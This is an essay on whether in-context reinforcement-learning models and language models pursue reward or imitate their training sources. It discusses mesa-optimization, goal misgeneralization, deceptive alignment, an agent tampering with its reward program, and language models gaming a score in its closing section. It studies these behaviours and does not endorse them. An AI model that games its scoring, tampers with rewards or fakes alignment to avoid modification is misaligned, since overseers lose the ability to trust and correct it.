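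Marks had much the same first reaction as Segerie, but wrote *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* after a closer reading made him doubt that the model's rules of thumb amounted to anything sophisticated enough to call a mesa-optimizer. One reader of his post thought generative models were already fairly good at simulating agents, so even a successful imitation of a crude reinforcement-learning algorithm would not have changed that reader's mind much.

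### An earlier dispute about agents trained on reward

There had already been a similar argument about networks that learned directly from reward. A forum post reported an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, about a paper his group had published in 2018. The group had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and the network kept improving at new tasks after the group fixed its weights. Botvinick described this as a second learning algorithm emerging from the first. The effect seemed to require only a network with memory, reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Some readers concluded that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid.

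Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts the result. If an agent does not know which arm of a bandit is best, a good policy has to depend on the rewards from earlier pulls. He compared this to an agent playing Pong, which has to look at the ball before it moves the paddle. He was happy for people to call the network's behaviour a learning algorithm, but thought the behaviour provided almost no evidence that the weights contained a search.

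Others defended a stronger interpretation. One pointed to research suggesting that such networks do more than repeat the last winning choice, because their internal activity tracks the statistics needed to infer which option is best. Another noted that Botvinick's group had run an experiment to distinguish look-ahead planning from learned habits, and that the group thought the results favoured planning. A sceptic answered that a network could solve at least some of the tasks with a much simpler rule, such as usually picking the image that had earned the most over the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random.

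Shah's reply applies to AD almost unchanged. To predict a learner well, a model has to take account of what the learner has experienced, so improvement with frozen weights follows from doing the training task properly. But misalignment means something different for AD. Botvinick's group trained their network to earn reward, so pursuing reward was its base objective. An AD model's base objective is to predict its source, so it would depart from that objective if it pursued reward by returning to a rewarding arm more reliably than the source did.

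Training a network directly on reward does not guarantee that it will stay closer to its base objective, as RL²'s failure on the reversed bandit shows.

### Three objectives the model could have

An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a way to compare candidate objectives. It predicts that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, with allowance for the biases of training. AD selects for accurate prediction, so training should strengthen a tendency to pursue reward where the source took rewarding actions and weaken it where the source did not.

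| Possible objective | How it would depart from the imitation loss | Whether AD could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the source accurately | Steers towards situations where the source is easy to predict | Yes, by comparing the model's probabilities with the source's, but no known test has looked |
| Raise the reward shown in the context | Leaves out mistakes that the source makes consistently | Yes in behaviour, but one would have to look inside the network to find search |
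| Reach a remembered place | Goes back there after the source would have given up | Yes, by moving the goal, though a fixed rule could explain the result |

A learned objective of accurate prediction could go wrong, even though it matches the base objective, if it covered the accuracy of later predictions as well as the current one. Suppose a source goes left or right equally often, and the model's loss on each later step is 0.1 nats on the left and 0.7 on the right. A model whose objective was low loss over the next ten steps would go left, because its total loss would be 6 nats lower than on the right.

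Training does not encourage a model to steer towards predictable situations. The excerpts are recordings, so the model's output never affects which step comes next. Giving the left turn a probability of 0.9 would raise the loss on that step from 0.69 to 1.20 nats and would make no later step easier to predict. The model's actions shape its context only at test time, when its weights are already frozen. If a model did steer this way, the habit would have come from the biases of training and not from any advantage it gave during training.

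An objective of raising reward has the opposite problem. Training penalises a model for playing better than its source, as in the two-armed example, and learning histories contain a lot of poor play. A network could keep a reward objective only if it also learned to reproduce the source's errors, for instance by working out the most rewarding action and then adding the right amount of noise. In an unfamiliar context, it might stop adding the noise but keep pursuing reward, which would reveal the misalignment. The reward it pursued would be the number shown in the context, which may differ from the true reward.

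The goal never moved in the original Dark Room histories, so reward always came from the same place. Once the source had settled on the goal, nothing in those histories penalised a model for heading to the remembered place. The Redwood essay uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result, such as a tendency to close brackets in computer code, so even the habit of returning to a remembered place would count. A motivation in this sense requires no search, so it need not be a mesa-objective.

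### How goals come apart outside training

Research has shown that reinforcement-learning agents can learn a goal that fits the training data but is still the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them towards the wrong end. Its formal definition requires that the agent earn little of the intended reward, and that its actions be more probable for a system pursuing some other reward than for one pursuing nothing. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require search.

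Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. It missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

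Which of two goals an agent will pursue can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a different maze task.

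Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between the two, but the choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young fitted one score to each object, and these scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting. Features of the first goal often kept their value after the second stage. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, its value grew and the agent learned less about the second goal's new features.

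These results count against assuming that a model without a fully specified goal will behave erratically in new situations. An AD model could behave quite coherently outside its training data too. Consistent choices reveal a behavioural objective, but they don't show that the agent is searching for anything, because it could make them by moving towards certain shapes.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a condition under which training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the agent's true return by more than $C$, where returns range from 0 to 1, and let the two goals agree in all other levels. Suppose training stops at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$,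 one of the policies at which training can stop pursues the wrong goal perfectly. If levels where the goals conflict make up a share $\beta$ of those the agent meets after training, this policy falls short of the best average return by more than $\beta C$.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal is good enough to pass. If 90% of later levels separate the goals and $C$ is 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45 of the possible return on those later levels. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

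The theorem is about reward, while AD is trained on an imitation loss that has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to AD directly. Its reasoning still helps to sort the candidate objectives. In histories full of mistakes, pursuing reward and predicting the source lead to different actions on a large share of steps, so training can correct a model that confuses the two. But once the source has found the goal, pursuing reward and heading for a remembered place always lead to the same actions in these histories. That makes $\alpha$ zero for that pair, so further training on the same histories would not correct a model that had learned the wrong one.

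A similar ambiguity can arise when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that might learn to give either the correct label or the one a human engineer would give. Both are optimal on the training data, and they differ only on inputs that would fool the engineer. AD could likewise learn to do what earns reward or what a well-trained source would do. Late histories hardly distinguish the two, because the source rarely errs in them.

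The usual remedy is to train on situations that separate the goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere too. But Langosco and colleagues found that more variation was needed in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, had always been in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

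Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that goes to the corner whether or not the cheese is there will then train on many levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy close to optimal under this scheme is also close to optimal on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. An AD experimenter could similarly look for contexts in which the model's probabilities differ most from the source's. This would be easy with UCB, whose next pull can be computed from any record, and harder with A3C, whose choice also depends on its weights.

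Even with better training, the experimenters could have chosen the wrong objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers state the wrong goal, and notes that both can happen at once. Experimenters who want a good learner but train a model to imitate a mediocre source have misspecified the goal. An AD model could copy that source's bad habits and also misgeneralize, walking to the goal's old location after the goal has moved.

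### Whether a perfect imitation of a reward-seeker is one

One response is that it makes no practical difference whether a model imitates improvement or pursues reward. If a model gives the same probabilities as a reward-seeker in every possible context, no behavioural test can tell them apart, and the model will do as much good or harm. It also counts as a reward-seeker if goals are defined by behaviour.

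The answer is different under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, by which a model that stores the right output for every input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. Such a table could in principle copy a reward-seeker exactly, but it could not exist in practice, because a ten-armed bandit has about $10^{130}$ possible records of 100 pulls. Any real network has to compress these records, and the shortest way to do so may be to compute much of what the learner computes. A real network is therefore more plausibly a mesa-optimizer than a table is, though a compressed copy need not use the same method as the original.

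The main weakness of the claim is the word "perfect". Training can make a model match its source on contexts like those in the histories, but a reward-seeker is interesting because of what it would do in other contexts. A model that matches the source in every Dark Room with a fixed goal could be any of the candidates described above.

The case for calling a model a reward-seeker also depends on whether it copied an optimizer. A3C's training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for weights that bring more reward. The policy it has reached at any moment turns observations into action probabilities and may involve no search. The case would therefore be much stronger for a model that copied A3C's whole way of learning than for one that recognised a stage of training and copied the policy typical of that stage.

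In 2022, a writer using the name janus suggested describing language models as simulators. On this account, the network is like a law of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that develop according to that law. A good predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, and its training objective does not favor any of them, so the network does not necessarily share the goals of whatever it simulates. A reader of Marks's post described AD similarly, as a model that simulates something that is learning.

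This distinction would matter most for a model trained on sources with opposed goals. Suppose half the sources learned to return to the rewarded cell and did so in 80% of episodes, while the other half learned to avoid it and returned in 10%. Before the context showed which kind of source had produced it, a good predictor would return 45% of the time. After one return, the probability of the first kind would be 89%, and the predicted chance of another return would rise to 72%. The same weights could produce either pattern, depending on the context, so it would be misleading to say that the network itself wanted the reward.

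Existing AD models were not trained on such a mixture. All their sources tried to earn reward, so the simulated agents differ in skill and goal location, but not in what they pursue. Every run therefore looks as if the network has one objective, whether or not it has any objective of its own.

Calling a network a simulator also doesn't make its behaviour safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* considers the view that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but that further training could leave it simulating one particular agent, which might have dangerous goals. AD is in a similar position once experimenters carry out its actions. If a source had learned to damage its surroundings for reward, a faithful simulation of it would damage them too.

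### Which arguments survive

If the imitation view is right, most of the concern is about the training data rather than the network. The model inherits whatever its sources pursued, so the people who choose the sources largely determine its behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about predicting people still applies in a modified form, because a network trained on varied and capable learners might need to reproduce some of their search to predict them. But the imitation view does not support the argument that the network would acquire a goal opposed to the base objective, because a model that reproduced a source's search and used it as the source did would still be doing what the loss trained it to do.

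If the reward view is right and the model searches for rewarding actions, the network would have a mesa-objective that nobody specified and that differs from its base objective. Hubinger and colleagues had no such example in 2019. On the weaker form of the view, the model only computes UCB's scores to predict UCB's pulls, so its use of reward serves the base objective and any search is trivial.

Neither form supports the most alarming part of the argument, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would behave as training required to avoid modification, then pursue its own goal once it was safe. It would have to detect that it was in training and have a goal that extended beyond it. The original Dark Room models received coordinates, actions and rewards, which contained no information about training, and no AD result shows a model giving up reward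 in one episode to gain reward in another.

If the narrow-rule view is right, AD is not an example of mesa-optimization, but goal misgeneralization remains possible. A model that kept walking efficiently to an empty cell would, like the CoinRun agent, move competently to the wrong place. Such a model could do only limited harm, because a rule for returning to a place doesn't produce new ways of getting there.

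The narrow-rule view is consistent with the prediction that more demanding training will produce optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues expected simple tasks to produce simple rules, and used noughts and crosses as their example. Their account would predict that a network finds a shortcut in Dark Room, and that result is little evidence of what a network would learn from the histories of learners whose tasks have no shortcut in common.

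## Setting a model's goal through its context

An AD model with fixed weights can move to one corner of a room in one run and to the opposite corner in the next. The weights determine how the model responds to each possible context, and the context differed between the runs. If a model's goal is the result its behaviour tends towards, then whoever fills the context helps to set that goal. The imitation and reward views differ on how much control that person has.

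### Rewards, examples and instructions

An experimenter can change the rewards that follow each action, place examples of behaviour in the context before a run, or give a language model written instructions.

| What the experimenter supplies | What it selects on the imitation view | What it selects on the reward view |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values | The task and stage of learning to reproduce | The results to maximise |
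| Example behaviour | The learner, task and stage to reproduce | Nothing directly, though examples show which actions bring reward |
| Written instructions | The kind of writer or agent to continue as | What to maximise, or how to interpret the scores |

In Dark Room, the experimenter's program computes the rewards and can reward any behaviour. On the imitation view, however, the rewards can only select among goals that some source pursued. Suppose the program rewards reaching one corner in odd-numbered episodes and the opposite corner in even-numbered ones. A capable reward-seeker could learn to alternate, but an imitator would have no learner to reproduce, because no source in the original histories had such a task.

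After four Dark Room episodes, any example behaviour has dropped out of an 80-step context. On the imitation view, the examples can still influence the model, because its own episodes come to resemble them and it then imitates those episodes. On the reward view, only information about the reward's location should last, renewed by each successful visit. In the prompting test by Laskin and colleagues, AD improved on whatever play it was given, so the skill level of the examples did not persist.

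AD models receive no text, so written instructions apply mainly to language models. On the imitation view, an instruction works because the training text paired similar instructions with responses that obeyed them. On the reward view, the model uses the instruction to determine what counts as success. Both views predict that a model will usually follow instructions. Their predictions differ more when an instruction conflicts with examples in the context, because an imitator should still tend to copy the examples.

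### One model and two corners

Suppose an AD model with a context of 80 steps has been trained in the basic Dark Room on histories whose goals never moved. For the first 300 episodes, the experimenter's program gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the top-left corner. For the next 300, it rewards only steps in the bottom-right corner, and for the last 300 it gives no reward. An agent that knows which corner is rewarded reaches it in eight steps and collects 13 per episode. The phases are long because, on a rough calculation, an agent that moves at random reaches a given corner in only about 1% of episodes.

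| Phase | Pursues reward | Copies its source | Follows the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at top left | Finds the corner, then returns every episode | Finds the corner, then returns more and more often | Finds the corner, then returns every episode |
| Reward at bottom right | Gives up the old corner after a few failures and searches | Keeps returning for a while, as a settled source would | Returns for four episodes, then wanders until it finds the new corner |
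| No reward | Keeps searching | Gives up the second corner slowly, then wanders like a beginner | Returns for four episodes, then wanders |

The first change works like the moving-goal test, in which an imitator can keep walking to the old goal after the rewards have left the context, because its own recent walks there are still in it. Once the agent has spent four episodes going to the second corner, the context contains nothing about the first, and all three views predict that the first corner no longer affects the agent's behavior.

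A context long enough to cover the whole run of 18,000 steps would make the last phase more informative. When the second corner stopped giving reward, a reward-seeker would have a reason to check the first corner again. An imitator would have no example of this to follow, since no source in its training had two goals.

The views also differ over who controls the agent. On the reward view, the experimenter decides where the agent goes but cannot change its goal, which is reward in all three phases. Anyone who could alter the displayed rewards would have the same power, including the agent if it could reach the program that computes them. On the imitation view, the people who chose the sources have already fixed the range of possible goals, and the experimenter's rewards select among them. The agent's own record can delay a change of goal. But the model does not pursue reward as such, and it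 would interfere with the program only if its sources had done so.

A preference stored in the weights would remain after the experimenter cleared the context. To look for one, the experimenter could start many runs with an empty context and record where the agent goes before its first reward. However, if most training goals had been in the top half of the room, the agent might drift upwards because training excerpts started at random points in the histories, often after the source had found its goal. The agent would then be accurately predicting the source's actions, so the drift wouldn't be evidence of a mesa-objective.

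### A reward and a budget

In their safety experiments, Kwon and colleagues come close to giving an AD model an instruction. Their model receives the current observation and a record of past observations, actions, rewards and costs. It also receives two numbers, the return still to be earned in the episode and the cost still allowed. The user chooses their starting values. The numbers fall as the agent earns reward and incurs cost, then reset for each new episode. The user can run the same weights with a small or large cost budget.

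The model learned how to use these numbers from a scripted teacher. Because the teacher was not a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the histories were closer to the artificial ones of Zisman and colleagues than to those of ordinary AD. In a 13 × 13 Dark Room with 50 hidden obstacles, the teacher tried new moves more often when more of its budget remained. With the maximum budget of 15 left, it tried a new move at every opportunity. With 3 left, it did so with a probability of 0.28 and otherwise waited, though never more than twice in a row. After finding the goal, it took the shortest known path that had used none of its budget.

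If the model imitates improvement, a small budget at test time leads it to reproduce the teacher's cautious search, whereas if it pursues reward, it tries to earn as much reward as it can within that budget.

Kwon and colleagues compared models trained on histories with varied starting budgets to models whose training histories all began with the maximum budget. In Dark Room, varying the budgets raised the final return by 0.167 to 0.894, lowered the cost by about 0.8 per episode, and reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. Returns also rose in the other four environments, although costs rose in some and fell in others. This fits the imitation view, because a model can't copy a response to small budgets that its teacher rarely showed. But a model that pursued reward would also need varied examples to learn what the budget number meant.

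Even with varied budgets, the Dark Room model overspent in 22.9% of test episodes, while its teacher overspent in only about 5% of training episodes. The comparison is rough because the test rooms had more goals and obstacles near the edges. The published results also average over many budgets, so they do not show how much the model's behaviour changes when the user changes only the budget.

The user can adjust the trade-off more directly with the multiplier $\lambda$ described earlier, which reduces the probability of actions with a high predicted cost. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to an action with a predicted cost of 1, and 0.3 to an action with a predicted cost of 0. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 lowers the probability of the first action to 0.46. The table compares results from the same weights with $\lambda$ fixed at 0 and with $\lambda$ updated after every episode. PointGoal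 and CarGoal are navigation tasks in which the return is the share of episodes that reach the goal. HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit.

| Environment | Final return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.877 → 0.832 | 3.64 → 3.45 | 20.9% → 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.156 → 0.164 | 10.20 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.506 → 0.461 | 14.28 → 11.80 | 20.1% → 16.4% |
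| HalfCheetah | 220.9 → 218.5 | 3.89 → 3.59 | 18.2% → 15.8% |
| Ant | 289.0 → 286.4 | 3.54 → 4.08 | 21.0% → 18.4% |

So the trade-off can change at test time without retraining, but the control is imprecise. In Ant, the adjusted model exceeded its cost budget less often but by more, about 12 on average instead of 7, and its average cost rose. The lower cost in Ant mentioned earlier was relative to a separately trained model and was already present with $\lambda$ at 0.

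Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given context, increasing $\lambda$ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next step. The proof does not extend to a whole episode, because different actions lead to different contexts and the prediction does not include later costs. The correction's effect is also little evidence of the model's own aims, since the correction adjusts the action probabilities regardless of what produced them.

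### Scores in a language model's context

Language models are trained very differently from AD models. The AD models of 2022 started from random weights and learned only from records of learners in one family of tasks. A language model first learns to predict a vast range of human text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. It has therefore often learned something about how to do a task before any score appears in its context.

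If such a model improves over repeated attempts, the cause may be the scores or the earlier attempts it can see. Experimenters can separate these explanations by removing or changing the scores.

In an early test, described in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to sort short texts into as many as 150 categories. After each guess, they told the model in a sentence whether it was right. The guess and the feedback could then appear in the context for later texts. On banking queries with 77 categories, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. The gains almost vanished when the researchers removed or reversed the feedback.

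The most successful versions kept only correct guesses in the context. In those versions, the experimenters' program used the reward to choose the examples, and the model could succeed by imitating them. The models did not learn effectively when the context contained every recent guess with its feedback, but they did learn to some extent when the program showed them a random selection of right and wrong guesses. That result is better evidence that the models used the feedback themselves, though Monea and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble learning from mistakes.

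In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models numerical rewards. Each prompt contained the earlier attempts with their scores, plus an instruction to try something completely different or to aim for a higher reward. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Over 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once when the two instructions alternated, 84% when it could choose between them, and 49% when the attempts were independent. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by estimating whether 24 could still be reached, and a separate program checked the answers.

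In ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science tasks with a maximum return of 100, the average best return was 88. A method in which the model criticised its own attempts in words reached 83.

Performance fell when Song and colleagues withheld informative rewards, which supports their claim that the models learn from reward. But the controls are imperfect. Setting every reward to 0 also signals to the model that every attempt failed. Another control removed the rewards but also changed the instruction, asking the model only to try something different.

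In a harder test, models had to write the abstracts of papers published after their training ended. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording the model recovered. It kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores of independent attempts soon levelled off. Since the model could not have memorised these abstracts, the scores probably gave it useful information.

Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier input. In 29% of them, attention to an earlier answer was significantly related to that answer's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The reward therefore affected the network's processing, but attention alone does not show that the network was pursuing reward.

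### When the rewards are wrong

A separate group, Kwon, Koh and colleagues, reached a very different conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026). They gave Qwen-3.5-9B repeated attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks. Its context contained earlier attempts with true, reversed, random or no rewards. In all four conditions, it did better than a model that saw no earlier attempts, and by similar amounts. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones.

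They then fixed the earlier attempts and varied only the rewards, testing six models on 60 programming problems each. True rewards beat no context in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but in only 14 of those did they also beat both random and reversed rewards. This count understates any effect of reward, because it treats ties as evidence that reward made no difference. Ties must have been common, because without them true rewards would have beaten both alternatives by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases, or 49, even if rewards were irrelevant.

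A more direct experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated programs from its context, which contained ten earlier attempts.

| What the model received | Repeated any of the ten | Repeated the best | Repeated the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Attempts with every reward set to 0 | about 27% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
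| True rewards and an instruction not to copy failures | about 30% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The first row is above zero because the model sometimes writes the same program without having seen it. Examples had by far the largest effect on repetition, and neither zero rewards nor the written instruction reduced it much. The imitation view predicts this when an instruction conflicts with examples. Reward did have some effect in the expected direction. When the experimenters labelled the best attempt as the worst, the model repeated it 1.6% of the time instead of 3.0%, a drop of only 1.4 percentage points but nearly half the original rate.

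The order of the examples mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised the rate at which the model repeated it to 13.2%. Kwon, Koh and colleagues found that scrambling the earlier attempts made little difference to the model's performance, but replacing them with attempts at a different task made it worse. They conclude that the improvement comes mainly from ordinary learning by example.

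Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict with the earlier studies. Monea and colleagues gave their models a new text each time, so accurate feedback on earlier answers was important. In the newer experiments, the model retried the same problem and often already had the necessary skills, so even a badly labelled attempt could lead it to a useful approach. Song and colleagues also used different models and more explicit instructions about reward, and their main scores counted the best attempt so far.

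The newer results are a reason not to treat a language model's improvement as proof that it learns from reward. They do not settle the question for AD, because Kwon, Koh and colleagues excluded models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. They also did not test language models above 100 billion parameters.

### Gaming a score

Reward feedback in context has also led language models to game a task's scoring, raising the score in ways the designers did not intend. This could happen in the abstract-writing test, where a measure of how much of the original wording appears in an answer can reward longer answers unless the experimenter limits their length. A model could then earn a higher score with a worse abstract.

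Such behaviour shows that a model can follow the measured score instead of the intended task when the two differ, even though its weights stay fixed during the run. It doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim of getting reward. The model may be obeying an instruction to produce an answer with a higher reward, copying an earlier attempt that exploited a loophole by accident, or following a habit from its previous training.

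Further runs could help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter could keep the scores but remove the instruction to raise them, or remove earlier attempts that used the loophole. If the gaming stopped, whatever was removed was probably responsible. If it continued in new runs with no scores, instructions or examples, it would more likely come from the weights, though it could still be a habit rather than pursuit of reward.
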